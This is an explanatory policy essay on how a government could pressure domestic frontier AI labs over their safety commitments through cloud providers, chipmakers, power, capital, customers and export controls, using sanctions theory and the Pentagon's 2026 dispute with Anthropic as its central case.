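# Using the compute supply chain to coerce domestic AI labs

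## What a frontier AI lab depends on, and who supplies it

On February 27, 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the American military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic’s AI Business*. Anthropic runs its Claude AI models mostly on computers rented from Amazon and Google, both of which sell to the military.

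A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. A safety commitment is any limit that such a lab sets on building, releasing or using its models, whether by policy, contract or charter. The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic was about commitments of this kind. A government that dislikes a safety commitment can try to pass a law against it or to coerce the lab. Coercion here means a threat of harm meant to change a lab's choice. This definition is broad enough to include a customer who threatens to take its business elsewhere, but it is adequate for identifying who could make such a threat. Often that is someone who has power over the lab's suppliers.

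A lab needs data, algorithms, skilled people and computing power ("compute"). *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is the easiest of these to control. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, whereas a chip is a physical object that its owner can refuse to hand over, and only a few companies make advanced chips. The paper is mainly about how governments could use control over compute to make AI safer, but it also lists the concentration of power among the risks.

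### The model and the cloud

Labs use compute mainly to train models and to answer customers' queries. In a training run, thousands of chips work together for weeks or longer on a huge body of data to produce a model, which is essentially a very large file of numbers. When a customer types a question, a server uses that file to calculate an answer. Training can be delayed more easily than queries, because customers are waiting for their answers. A lab that lost its compute would therefore lose revenue on the first day and feel the loss of its next model some months later.

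Either the lab answers the query on chips it rents, or a cloud company runs the model on its own machines and sells access to its own customers, as Amazon does through a service called Bedrock. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's hardware, estimates that the second arrangement would add roughly 25 percent to Anthropic's compute. When Microsoft serves OpenAI's models this way, OpenAI gets part of the revenue but has no operational control of the machines.

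OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, while Google, Meta and xAI (Elon Musk's lab, now part of SpaceX) mostly own theirs. This is probably the most important difference between the labs for coercion. Nobody can evict Google DeepMind from Google's data centers, although a government could still pressure Google.

In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon had 26 percent of the world cloud market, Microsoft 19 percent and Google 16 percent, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Oracle and Alibaba had 4 percent each, SpaceX 3 percent, and CoreWeave, which specializes in renting out AI chips, 2 percent.

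By the usual yardstick this isn't a very concentrated market. Antitrust agencies use the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which adds up the squares of the market shares sᵢ:

HHI = 10,000 × Σ sᵢ²

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, scored the layers of the AI supply chain on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, a measure of market concentration on which a monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. Cloud scored 1,410, which is below the 1,800 threshold US agencies use for a highly concentrated market.

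A frontier lab's position is worse than that number suggests, because the cloud market includes web hosting and payroll systems, while a lab needs hundreds of thousands of AI chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Meta is itself a competing lab and has been renting extra capacity.

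Labs don't publish how long they would need to switch compute suppliers, so this can only be estimated roughly from lead times elsewhere in the industry. CoreWeave disclosed in 2025 that it was earning money from new hardware within weeks of receiving it, down from about three months. That doesn't include the wait for the hardware to arrive. The multi-gigawatt expansions that Anthropic signed with Amazon and Google in April 2026 will take years to come online in full.

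The best case for replacing lost compute is a finished data center whose owner wants a tenant. Anthropic found one in 2026, when it rented all of xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, more than it had spent on all its compute in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 has about 300,000 "H100-equivalents" (the H100 is a common Nvidia chip used as a unit of compute). Anthropic had probably ended 2025 with a little over a million. It therefore seems plausible that Anthropic could replace part of its capacity within weeks or months, at a high price, but would need years to replace Amazon or Google altogether. Anthropic already runs on Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's chips, so it has done much of the software work that a move would require.

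Like the older suppliers, the new one, SpaceX, works for the Pentagon. SpaceX launches military satellites, and Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have shared a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion since 2022. All of these companies are American, and most of their machines are in the United States. Customs records in Epoch AI's *AI chips* suggest that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up there.

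### The data center and its power

One AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) puts the capacity of the world's AI data centers at tens of gigawatts by late 2025, comparable to New York State's peak demand. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts, three times as much as a year earlier.

No single company dominates electricity supply the way Nvidia dominates chips. The main limit on a lab's power supply is the wait for a grid connection. A typical new American power plant waits about five years for one, Akimitsu reports, up from less than two in 2008, and a new transmission line can take four to eight years. A lab that lost its data centers and had to build from nothing would therefore need roughly five years, unless it found a site that already had a connection or generated its own power.

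In the United States, local boards decide on land use, state commissions regulate utilities, and federal regulators oversee transmission between states. Any of them can slow a project, and public authorities can attach conditions to a grid connection. Ireland, for example, where data centers used 22 percent of the country's electricity in 2024, now requires new ones to provide generation or storage to match the power they request (Marciniak 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*).

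### The chip

Nvidia, an American company, designed about half of the AI chips that the five largest designers had shipped by late 2025. Because its chips are powerful, they made up over 66 percent of the AI computing capacity in use, according to Epoch AI. Google came second with its TPU chips, and Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei had smaller shares. Akimitsu, using analysts' estimates, puts a single firm's share of the market at about 86 percent, but those estimates may leave out chips that Google and Amazon build mainly for their own data centers. Shipments of Google's TPUs, the main alternative to Nvidia's chips, are growing quickly. Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped roughly 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the computing power of the previous quarter's shipments.

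A lab that wanted to stop depending on existing chip designers could design its own chip, as OpenAI and others have begun to do, but this would take at least about 16 months. Design alone takes a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS. Epoch AI estimates that the factory then starts on the logic die, the part that does the calculating, about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships. Buying another designer's existing chip would be faster, perhaps taking months, depending on the queue and how much software the lab has to rewrite.

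A lab that could not buy new chips would keep working with the ones it had. For leading chips, the median time between release and the last frontier model trained on them was 3.9 years. But the lab would fall behind competitors whose compute was tripling or quadrupling every year. By contrast, if a cloud provider cut the lab off, the effect would be immediate.

### The factory and the lithography machine

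Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all send their chip designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which does about 90 percent of the world's advanced chip fabrication. TSMC's share of contract chipmakers' total sales, which include older kinds of chip, reached a record 72.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, compared with Samsung's 5.9 percent, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026).

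An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is fast and expensive. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States supply practically all of it, and the largest of them has a share of about 57 percent. The memory and logic must then be joined in one package, and TSMC also does about 90 percent of that work. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four big American designers used over 90 percent of the world's supply of this memory and packaging but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic. A newcomer would therefore compete with them mostly for memory and packaging.

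Intel and Samsung are possible substitutes for TSMC. Both had products made with the newest generation of processes, called 2-nanometer, on the market in early 2026, months before TSMC expected to, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But a chip designed for one company's factory can't simply be made in another's, so switching would probably require redoing much of the design and add a year or more. Waiting for space at TSMC is also unattractive, since its 3-nanometer lines are continuously full, according to Zeng's *Foundry 2.0* (2026).

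All of these factories depend on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print features smaller than a virus onto silicon. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes these machines, so the factories have no other supplier to switch to. The Dutch government has jurisdiction over ASML, as Taiwan's has over TSMC, and the United States and several of its allies control exports of the machines.

### Which suppliers could hurt a single lab

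A hub is a firm or institution that carries much of a network's traffic and is hard to replace. TSMC and ASML are clearly hubs, but the cloud companies are a less obvious case. Akimitsu's main finding is that concentration rises steeply with distance from the customer. The HHI is about 1,150 for the use of AI models, 1,410 for cloud, 4,174 for memory, 8,100 for packaging and 10,000 for lithography.

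A single American lab seems more exposed to coercion through its cloud provider than through companies at the far end of the chain, such as ASML and TSMC. Labs don't normally buy from those companies. If TSMC withheld wafers, it would be withholding them from Nvidia or Google, and the shortage would spread across the whole industry. Amazon knows which machines Anthropic is using and could shut off only those. A supplier is useful for coercing one lab if it is hard to replace, can tell that lab apart from its other customers, and has something to lose if it refuses the government. The big cloud companies meet all three conditions fairly well, despite their modest HHI.

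They could also do harm by raising prices, without cutting anyone off. When an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1 percent rise in the input's price raises that cost by about θ percent. Akimitsu applies this to gallium, a metal used in chipmaking, of which China produces about 99 percent. Gallium is such a small part of a chip's cost that its price hardly matters, and the danger is being unable to get it. By contrast, chips and computing time make up 54 to 62 percent of spending at the leading AI companies for which Epoch AI has a breakdown, so a 10 percent rise in their price would add 5 or 6 percent to a lab's total costs.

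### Capital, customers and permission

Frontier labs depend on investors because they spend heavily before they know what a model will earn. Replacing an investor requires a funding round, which probably takes months when capital is easy to raise. Some investors are also suppliers. Marciniak points out that one company can be a lab's infrastructure provider, investor and competitor at once. Amazon and Google are all three to Anthropic.

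The government is also a customer, though a small one. Angelo (2026), in *Hegseth issues an ultimatum to 'woke AI' startup Anthropic*, put the Pentagon business at stake at $200 million. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $9 billion at the start of 2026 and $30 billion by the end of March, so the contract's entire value was 0.7 to 2.2 percent of a year's sales. Anthropic could absorb that loss, but losing every customer that also works for the military would be much more serious, which is why it quickly insisted that the law allowed the Pentagon to restrict only the use of Claude in military contracts.

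The last input is legal permission. No American statute requires a general license to release an AI model, but the Commerce Department administers export controls that can apply to technology a company sends abroad or shares with foreign nationals in the United States. A lab can't replace this input without moving to another country.

The table puts the inputs side by side. The switching times are the rough estimates explained above.

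| Input | Who controls it | Time to switch | Government with jurisdiction | Do they also sell to the US government? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% | Weeks or months for a slice, years for a main provider | United States | Yes, all three, including to the Pentagon |
| Power and sites | Local utilities and grid operators | About five years for a new power plant | US federal, state and local authorities | Yes, utilities supply bases and federal offices |
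| AI chips | Nvidia, over 66% of capacity in use | Months for another vendor's chip, 16 months or more for a new design | United States | Yes, largely through server makers |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Unclear, as supply is short | South Korea, United States | Mostly inside other companies' hardware |
| Fabrication and packaging | TSMC, about 90% of each | A year or more | Taiwan | Mostly through American chip designers |
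| Lithography | ASML, 100% | No alternative | Netherlands | Hardly, as its customers are chipmakers |
| Capital | Amazon and Google (Anthropic), Microsoft (OpenAI), financial investors | Months | Mostly United States | The technology companies do |
| Large customers | Businesses and government agencies | Varies | Mostly United States | Many do |
| Permission to export | US Commerce Department | No alternative | United States | It is part of the government |

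## How control of a network hub becomes power over others

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index began as a measure of political power. The economist Albert Hirschman devised it in the early 1940s, after Germany had used trade to pressure its neighbors, to show how heavily a country depended on a few trading partners. According to *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025), economists kept the index and mostly forgot the theory that came with it.

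Hirschman studied dependence between pairs of countries. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, described a different source of power, control over the hub of a network that everyone else has to use. When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, many of the penalties applied to foreign companies, including some with no presence in America. Those companies could not ignore the penalties because so much of the world's financial network runs through the United States. Farrell and Newman call using such a position to coerce others "weaponized interdependence". Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines it a little more broadly, as exploiting a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

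### Why networks grow lopsided

A network consists of nodes, such as banks or companies, and the ties between them. Farrell and Newman argue that power usually becomes more concentrated as a network grows. A newcomer is slightly more likely to connect to a node that already has many ties, so small early leads turn into large ones. Many services also become more useful as more people join them. A well-connected node has more information about what is going on, which gives others another reason to connect to it. To replace an existing hub, a rival has to offer something better and get many users to switch at the same time.

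SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks, grew in this way. European and American banks set it up in 1973, partly to avoid depending on a system owned by the bank that later became Citibank. About 500 firms in 22 countries used SWIFT in 1977. By 2016 some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries used it, and the banks had come to depend on SWIFT instead.

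Farrell and Newman treat oil as an exception to this pattern, because it has so many suppliers that nobody controls a single point through which it all passes. Computing power probably falls somewhere between oil and a network like SWIFT. Large providers have advantages of scale, but a lab gains little from other labs using the same cloud. It can leave without persuading others to come along, if it can find chips elsewhere. So a lab should be less locked in to Amazon than a bank is to SWIFT.

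### Cutting off access and watching the traffic

The chokepoint effect is the power that comes from denying others access to a hub. One example is the exclusion of Iranian banks from SWIFT in 2012. That January an American advocacy group, United Against Nuclear Iran, complained to SWIFT that Iran was using the network to finance a nuclear weapons program. On February 2 the Senate Banking Committee adopted language that would have let the US government sanction SWIFT. In March the European Union prohibited SWIFT from serving the Iranian banks on its sanctions list, and SWIFT disconnected them, including Iran's central bank. Lifting the ban became one of Iran's main aims in the nuclear negotiations, and the eventual deal lifted it.

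Farrell and Newman think the United States and Europe would have achieved much less by closing only their own markets, because Iran could have found other partners. Going through SWIFT let the United States and Europe cut Iranian banks off from third countries too, without having to persuade thousands of banks one at a time.

The panopticon effect is the power that whoever controls a hub gains from seeing the information that passes through it. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a few guards could watch everyone. Much of the world's internet traffic passes through American companies and cables that land in the United States. Under the PRISM program, the US government could compel technology companies to hand over records about non-Americans. Michael Hayden, a former director of the National Security Agency, said, "This is a home game for us." European governments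 also spied, but they had no comparable hubs and relied heavily on what the Americans chose to share.

A state can use these effects only if it has physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions able to act. The European Union had SWIFT's headquarters on its territory but nothing like the US Treasury's sanctions office, and Farrell and Newman doubt that it would have acted against Iran without American pressure. The United States had the internet's hubs but few legal tools for making technology companies cut people off, and several administrations believed that an open internet served American interests. The government therefore monitored internet traffic but mostly did not restrict access.

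The evidence for this theory is suggestive but thin. Farrell and Newman call their two cases a "plausibility probe", and two cases can't establish how often hub power works. A later event also doesn't fit the theory well. In 2018 the United States wanted Iranian banks off SWIFT again, and the European Union objected. Read strictly, the theory implies that the two had to agree, because they shared control of the hub. But SWIFT dropped the main Iranian banks once it faced American sanctions. A credible threat against a hub sometimes seems to be enough for a government to get its way, even when another government has the better legal claim to the hub.

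### Joining threats together

A government that controls several things a target needs can threaten to cut them all off at once. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) presents an economic model of this, in which a dominant country, the "hegemon", makes demands of foreign firms over which it has no direct legal control. A firm complies only if complying leaves it at least as well off as refusing. This condition, called the participation constraint, limits what the hegemon can demand.

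In the main version of the model, the hegemon's power comes from giving suppliers more reason to trust a firm. A firm that takes delivery and then doesn't pay ordinarily loses only the supplier it cheated. The hegemon can arrange for all the suppliers to drop a firm that cheats any one of them. The firm now has much more to lose by cheating, so suppliers are willing to sell it more, and its profits rise. The hegemon can then demand a concession that costs the firm up to the amount it has gained. Clayton and colleagues prove that the hegemon never does worse by combining all its threats.

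That model can be extended to the cruder threat of cutting off anyone who refuses, which their 2025 paper covers in more detail. The power of this threat is limited by how much the target would lose by refusing.

Suppose a government wants a hypothetical lab to drop a safety commitment. Dropping it would cost the lab $7 billion, counting the staff and customers who would leave. Losing its cloud provider would cost $2 billion, losing its large customers $3 billion, and losing its export licenses $4 billion. The lab would refuse under any single threat, because the worst would cost it only $4 billion. Threats to both its large customers and its licenses would leave it indifferent, because losing both would cost exactly $7 billion. Under all three threats it would face a loss of $9 billion, so it would give in.

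In this example, joining the threats lets the government demand one concession that burdens the lab by up to 9, instead of three smaller ones that burden it by up to 2, 3 and 4. The total is the same either way. This matters for safety commitments, many of which are hard to divide because a contract either forbids a use or doesn't.

The costs also won't add up so neatly in practice. A lab with no cloud can't serve its customers anyway, so losing both may cost less than the sum. Suppliers that can replace each other have the opposite effect. Clayton and colleagues give the example of natural gas: a threat to withhold one variety is useless when others are available, but a threat to withhold all of them is very powerful. Their 2025 paper has a formula for this, in which the target is a country buying many inputs:

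loss = β/(σ − 1) × ln(1/(1 − Ω))

Ω is the share of the target's spending that the threat covers, σ measures how easily the target can substitute one input for another, and β measures returns to scale. Here σ must be above 1. If two suppliers each account for 40 percent of the target's spending, losing both does about three times as much harm as losing one. By analogy, the threat of losing Amazon and Google together could be far worse for a lab than the threat of losing either one.

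The lab also has to believe the threat. If it thinks the government will follow through with probability p, its expected loss from refusing is 9p, and it should give in only if p is above 7/9, or about 78 percent. The lab has a reason to doubt the threat, because carrying one out usually hurts the side that made it. But a government that deals with many companies may accept the damage to make its next threat credible.

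The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic involved something close to a joint threat. The Pentagon wanted an "all lawful uses" clause in its contract, which would allow it to use the company's models for anything legal. *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists three consequences that people expected, in some combination, if Anthropic refused. The Pentagon could cancel the contract. It could invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government force companies to do certain things. Or it could formally designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would let an agency exclude the company from certain government systems and from contractors' work on them.

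The Defense Production Act doesn't fit the model, because compelling a company takes away its choice instead of making one option worse. The other two threats do fit, and the designation was by far the larger. Rosen (2026), of Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, recounts that Anthropic still refused and the designation followed. If the model is right, Anthropic either valued its commitments more than it feared the losses, or doubted that the Pentagon would or legally could impose them.

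Joint threats are not bad in themselves in the model. Clayton and colleagues compare the hegemon with an imaginary planner who has the same powers but cares about everyone's welfare. The planner would also combine all the threats. But it would demand no money, and it would use its leverage to correct harms to everyone, while the hegemon focuses mainly on harms to its own country. A government could use the same suppliers to make a lab adopt a precaution that protects the public but that the lab wouldn't pay for on its own.

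### The same theory inside one country

Both theories are about foreign targets. Governments can already tax and regulate domestic companies, so they would most likely use hub power at home to get something they can't get by law, because the legislature won't pass it or a court would strike it down. Clayton and colleagues similarly argue that this kind of power is useful against foreign targets where formal agreements are unenforceable or politically unpalatable.

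A government can easily establish jurisdiction over companies at home. In 2012 the United States needed European cooperation to get at SWIFT, whereas Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia are all American companies. The labs are even easier to reach. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licenses before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how Anthropic turned the models off for everyone because it couldn't quickly separate those users from the rest. A single agency had taken two products off the world market without any other government's agreement.

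Exit is harder for a domestic lab than for a foreign target. European politicians could at least discuss building payment channels beyond American reach. An American lab that moves from Amazon to Google remains under the same government, as does its new supplier. To escape, the lab would have to move its staff, headquarters and computing abroad, and the government could use export controls to stop some of the technology from leaving.

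A domestic target has some institutional advantages over a foreign one. Farrell and Newman note that a state's coercive powers are often slow to grow, partly because people fear that the state will use them at home. In 2026 this happened to Anthropic. The Pentagon designated it under two statutes that Congress had written to protect federal systems from foreign adversaries, and it was the first American company to be designated this way, Quartz (2026) reports. But an American company can challenge the government in court, lobby Congress and wait for the next election, and its employees, investors and customers can vote. A foreign bank can do some of this, but it has far less support in Congress. Courts and elections can make the government's leverage slower and less certain without removing it, and a lab that expects to win in court has less reason to give in.

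The hegemon in the model also shows restraint because it counts domestic firms' profits as part of national welfare. It therefore never takes money from them and, other things being equal, interferes less with what they buy. Whether real governments behave this way depends on whether they care about the company. An administration that considers a lab disloyal or dangerous might not mind the lab's losses.

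The panopticon effect may also be weaker at home. PRISM targeted people outside the United States, and after Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013, legal reforms partly limited the government's access to Americans' data. Still, a cloud provider knows roughly how much computing a lab is using and when. If officials could get that information, they might be able to tell when a large training run was under way, or how badly cutting its capacity would hurt the lab.

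### Overuse and exit

Farrell and Newman warn that using hub power can weaken it. Others stay in a network only as long as its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and each use of the hub as a weapon adds to the drawbacks. After the United States excluded the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE from its supply chains, China's government reconsidered its reliance on foreign chips. When Western countries threatened to cut Russia off from SWIFT, Vladimir Putin said that the Americans were "cutting the branch they are sitting on". Farrell and Newman worry more about allies than about rivals, because Europeans already control some hubs and could plausibly build others. Companies may also leave if state control becomes too expensive for them.

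Targets may not have to reduce their exposure much to be safer. In the formula above, cutting the share of spending exposed to a threat from 90 to 80 percent reduces the potential loss about five times as much as cutting it from 30 to 20 percent. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2024) conclude that countries could get much of the security they want with little fragmentation of the world economy. The danger is that countries acting alone will fragment the economy more than they need to.

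This is less reassuring for a lab than for a country, because a lab's exposure depends on the total share of its computing that the government can reach, however many companies supply it. A lab that divides its computing evenly between Amazon, Google and SpaceX is well protected in a dispute with Amazon but has very little protection in a dispute with the federal government, unless some of those suppliers would refuse to cooperate with the government.

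Foreign customers have more freedom to leave. Woodward and Rogoyski advise countries without frontier labs to negotiate guarantees of access, run models on hardware they control, and keep models with downloadable weights in reserve. They don't expect many countries to replace the American labs, since two countries hold about 90 percent of the computing power for frontier AI and the cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. So if the government overused its leverage, American labs would probably lose some foreign business before the government lost much of that leverage. The damage is also slow, so an official who wants a concession this year may not be in office when the alternatives are ready.

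Other scholars doubt that hubs confer so much power. The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, whose work Farrell and Newman set out to rebut, argued that global networks have several hubs, that the other nodes form links with each other over time, and that dependence is usually mutual. The sanctions on Russian oil and gas after the invasion of Ukraine partly support this view. Clayton and colleagues note that the sanctions were less effective because China and India were alternative buyers.

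The cloud market looks more like the networks Keohane and Nye describe than like SWIFT. Akimitsu's concentration score for the market is about what seven companies of equal size would produce, so a lab in a dispute with one provider can turn to another. But having several providers hardly matters if one government can get them all to act together. The critics' point about mutual dependence is harder to answer. If Amazon and Google cut Anthropic off, they would lose a large customer and damage their own investment, so a government that wants them to do it has to threaten them with something worse.

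## Secondary sanctions: pressure applied through third parties

The United States has a well-developed practice of threatening foreign companies with sanctions of their own unless they give up a customer they would rather keep.

### Primary and secondary sanctions

A primary sanction bans a government, or people under its jurisdiction, from dealing with a target. According to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, American primary sanctions generally apply to US citizens and permanent residents wherever they are, to companies organized in the United States, and to anyone physically in the country. A secondary sanction penalizes third parties for dealing with a target. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers American sanctions, uses the term only for penalties on people and companies outside the United States.

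An American bank that lends money to a sanctioned Russian arms maker violates a primary sanction. A Turkish bank that lends it lira, with no American involved, generally doesn't, but the United States can still punish the Turkish bank by cutting it off from American banks.

The distinction is less clear in practice. Fadavi Ardekani (2020), of the French bank BNP Paribas, notes that there is no single agreed definition, but many people would ask whether the activity has some connection to the United States. Dollar payments usually do, because they go through American banks, which reject any that involve people on the main sanctions list (Brookings, 2024). A foreign bank can therefore violate a primary sanction without having any staff in America.

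According to OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026), the United States once kept secondary sanctions for a few programs, such as the one on Iran, and now uses them more widely. Most other programs also let OFAC sanction foreigners who give a target "material support". So a foreign company runs some risk even where no rule mentions secondary sanctions.

The sanctions on Russia show how the threat can grow. Under an order of December 2023, a foreign bank that handled certain transactions for Russia's military industry could lose its correspondent accounts, which it holds at American banks to move dollars, or the Treasury could freeze all its American property (Clyde & Co, *The U.S. Expands Secondary Sanctions Regime to Non-U.S. Financial Institutions*, 2024). In June 2024 OFAC redefined Russia's "military-industrial base" to include everyone sanctioned under the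 main executive order on Russia (Fernandez and Caballero, *OFAC Expands Secondary Sanctions Targeting FFIs Transacting with Sanctioned Russian Persons*, 2024). Banks that had checked their customers against the old definition had to check them again.

### The third party's calculation

In a secondary sanction, the government threatens third parties that do business with the target. Each one compares the value of that business with what it might lose by keeping it. If enough of them stop dealing with the target, the target is isolated, and the government hopes that it will give in.

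Here is a hypothetical example. A supplier earns 10 a year from business that depends on the government and 3 a year from a lab. The government orders its contractors to stop dealing with the lab. If the supplier stays and the government enforces the order, the supplier loses the 10. With p as the chance of enforcement, the expected loss from staying is 10p, and the supplier should drop the lab when

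10p > 3, or p > 30 percent.

The chance of enforcement depends on whether officials think the order covers the supplier's dealings with the lab, and whether they then decide to punish those dealings. Suppose the law lets the government bar the lab's models only from military work, and the supplier has already removed them from that work. The made-up numbers below show how the supplier's decision changes with the order.

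| Situation | Chance officials think the order covers the supplier | Chance they then punish it | Chance of enforcement | Expected loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear order, military work only | 5% | 80% | 4% | 0.4 | Stay |
| Vague order | 50% | 80% | 40% | 4 | Leave |
| Vague order, then an injunction | 50% | 20% | 10% | 1 | Stay |

Under the vague order, the supplier gives up business that the law allows. This is over-compliance, in which third parties cut more ties than the law requires because they fear penalties or can't tell what is allowed. The government gets a result it had no power to order, without having to punish anyone.

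An injunction in this case is a court order that stops the government from enforcing its own order. Some risk of enforcement remains, because a higher court might lift the injunction and officials might quietly give the next contract to someone else. A supplier that has already left also may not return, because moving back costs money.

The 30 percent threshold is the lab's business divided by the government's. A company that earned 10 from the government and 0.5 from the lab would leave at 5 percent. So a vague order should drive off the lab's minor business partners first, and suppliers with a large stake in the lab should hold out longer. Legal costs lower the threshold. If the supplier had to spend 1 a year on lawyers and audits to keep the lab as a customer, it would leave at 20 percent.

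A supplier also has more reason to stay with the lab if it expects the others to stay. If every large cloud company kept serving the lab, the government would have trouble punishing all of them, since it needs their services too. If all but one had left, it could easily make an example of the last one. A threat can therefore succeed mainly because everyone expects it to. However, a lab that has lost most of its suppliers will pay more to keep the rest, which gives them more reason to stay. If the lab's business became worth 5 to the supplier, the threshold would rise to 50 percent.

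Governments have a legitimate reason to leave sanctions somewhat vague, since evaders can go right up to a precise line. They may also not want to have to prove what a third party knew. Under the rules on Russia, OFAC can sanction a foreign bank without establishing that it had reasonable knowledge of the conduct, according to Oliver Wyman's *Navigating Compliance Risk Amid Russia Sanctions*. This makes evasion harder, but an honest bank can't make itself safe by being careful, so it has more reason to avoid the whole category of customers.

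### BNP Paribas and the banks that withdrew

In June 2014 BNP Paribas agreed to plead guilty to moving more than $8.8 billion through the American financial system for sanctioned clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba. The bank had removed the clients' names from payment messages and routed money through other banks to hide its source. The U.S. Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Agrees to Plead Guilty and to Pay $8.9 Billion* puts the total penalty at $8.9736 billion. New York's financial regulator also required the bank to part with 13 employees, including its group chief operating officer, and to suspend dollar clearing for a year in the business lines most involved.

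This was legally a primary sanctions case, because the payments went through the United States. But it is still good evidence of how secondary pressure works, because BNP Paribas was a foreign third party and every other international bank learned from its punishment. The penalty was far larger than banks had reason to expect. BNP Paribas had set aside $1.1 billion for legal costs, and the previous record was the $1.9 billion that HSBC paid in 2012. In terms of the example above, banks now had to raise their estimates of both the size and the probability of a loss.

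Many banks responded by "de-risking", which means dropping whole groups of customers instead of judging each one. The number of active correspondent relationships between banks fell 15.5 percent from 2011 to 2017, and 23 percent for dollar business, according to Financial Stability Board figures in ABA Banking Journal's *Basel* (2018). The decline began before the BNP Paribas case, so that case can't explain all of it.

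*Broken Relationships* (Borchert, De Haas and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence on the damage. It studies 224,346 exporting companies in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey. None of these countries was a target in the BNP Paribas case. The paper compares companies in towns where at least one bank had lost a correspondent bank with similar companies in towns where no bank had, before and after the loss. This method, difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would otherwise have developed in the same way.

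Companies in the affected towns immediately became 3.8 percentage points less likely to export, and 35.2 points less likely after four years. Their exports were 53.2 percent lower after two years. Domestic sales made up for only part of the loss, and after four years the companies employed 11.8 percent fewer people. They had done nothing to provoke this, and most apparently couldn't fix it by switching banks.

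Borchert and colleagues also surveyed 91 banks in 28 countries about why their correspondents had left. The most common answer, from 37 percent, was that the business no longer justified the cost of the extra checks on customers. Another 32 percent blamed stricter enforcement of the rules against money laundering and terrorist financing, and only 3 percent blamed weaker demand. This fits the calculation above, in which a third party may leave because of the cost of staying safe, even if it thinks punishment is unlikely. The effect on access to dollars was especially large. The share of banks that found dollars difficult or impossible to get rose from 7 percent in 2013 to 26 percent in 2019, according to the team's policy brief, *How the Withdrawal of Global Correspondent Banks Hurts Emerging Europe*.

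These results overstate the effect of sanctions, because the United States was also enforcing its money-laundering laws more strictly. Some of the withdrawal was reasonable. Moldova lost 56 percent of its correspondents between 2011 and 2016, but Moldovan and Latvian banks had run a scheme that laundered at least $20 billion. The data don't show whether a bank left because it had found crime or because it was afraid.

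### How often sanctions work

That third parties leave doesn't mean that the target gives in. On this second question, scholars have disagreed for decades.

The classic study is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott. Its 1990 edition covered 115 cases from 1914 to 1990 and counted 40 of them, about a third, as successes. Pape (1997) reviewed those 40 in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* and accepted only 5. In his view, force had settled 18 of them, 8 lacked evidence that the target had conceded, 6 were not really economic sanctions, and 3 were unclear. That reduced the success rate to about 4 percent of the 115 cases.

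Much of this dispute is about what to count as a success. According to the summary of Pape (1998), *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*, Elliott replied that the study had asked whether sanctions contributed to an outcome, and that Pape had misread it as asking whether they caused it. Pape stood by his findings. If an army forces a government out of a territory after months of sanctions, the sanctions may have helped, but they would probably have failed without the army. Pape's standard is therefore better for judging whether economic pressure is enough by itself, while Elliott's is better for judging whether it is worth adding to other kinds of pressure.

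More recent data give a result close to the original third. *Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) describes a database of 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023. The New York Times (2022) reported that the database's creators, using an earlier version, had found that sanctions fully achieved about 35 percent of their stated goals and at least partly achieved about half. Two of them cautioned that such judgments are partly subjective.

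Scholars agree more that sanctions can do economic damage without achieving their political goals. Felbermayr and colleagues recall that in 1990 economists tended to expect sanctions to drive Iraq out of Kuwait within a year, while many political scientists doubted it. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, nearly all scholars expected sanctions to do serious economic harm but expected Russia to stay.

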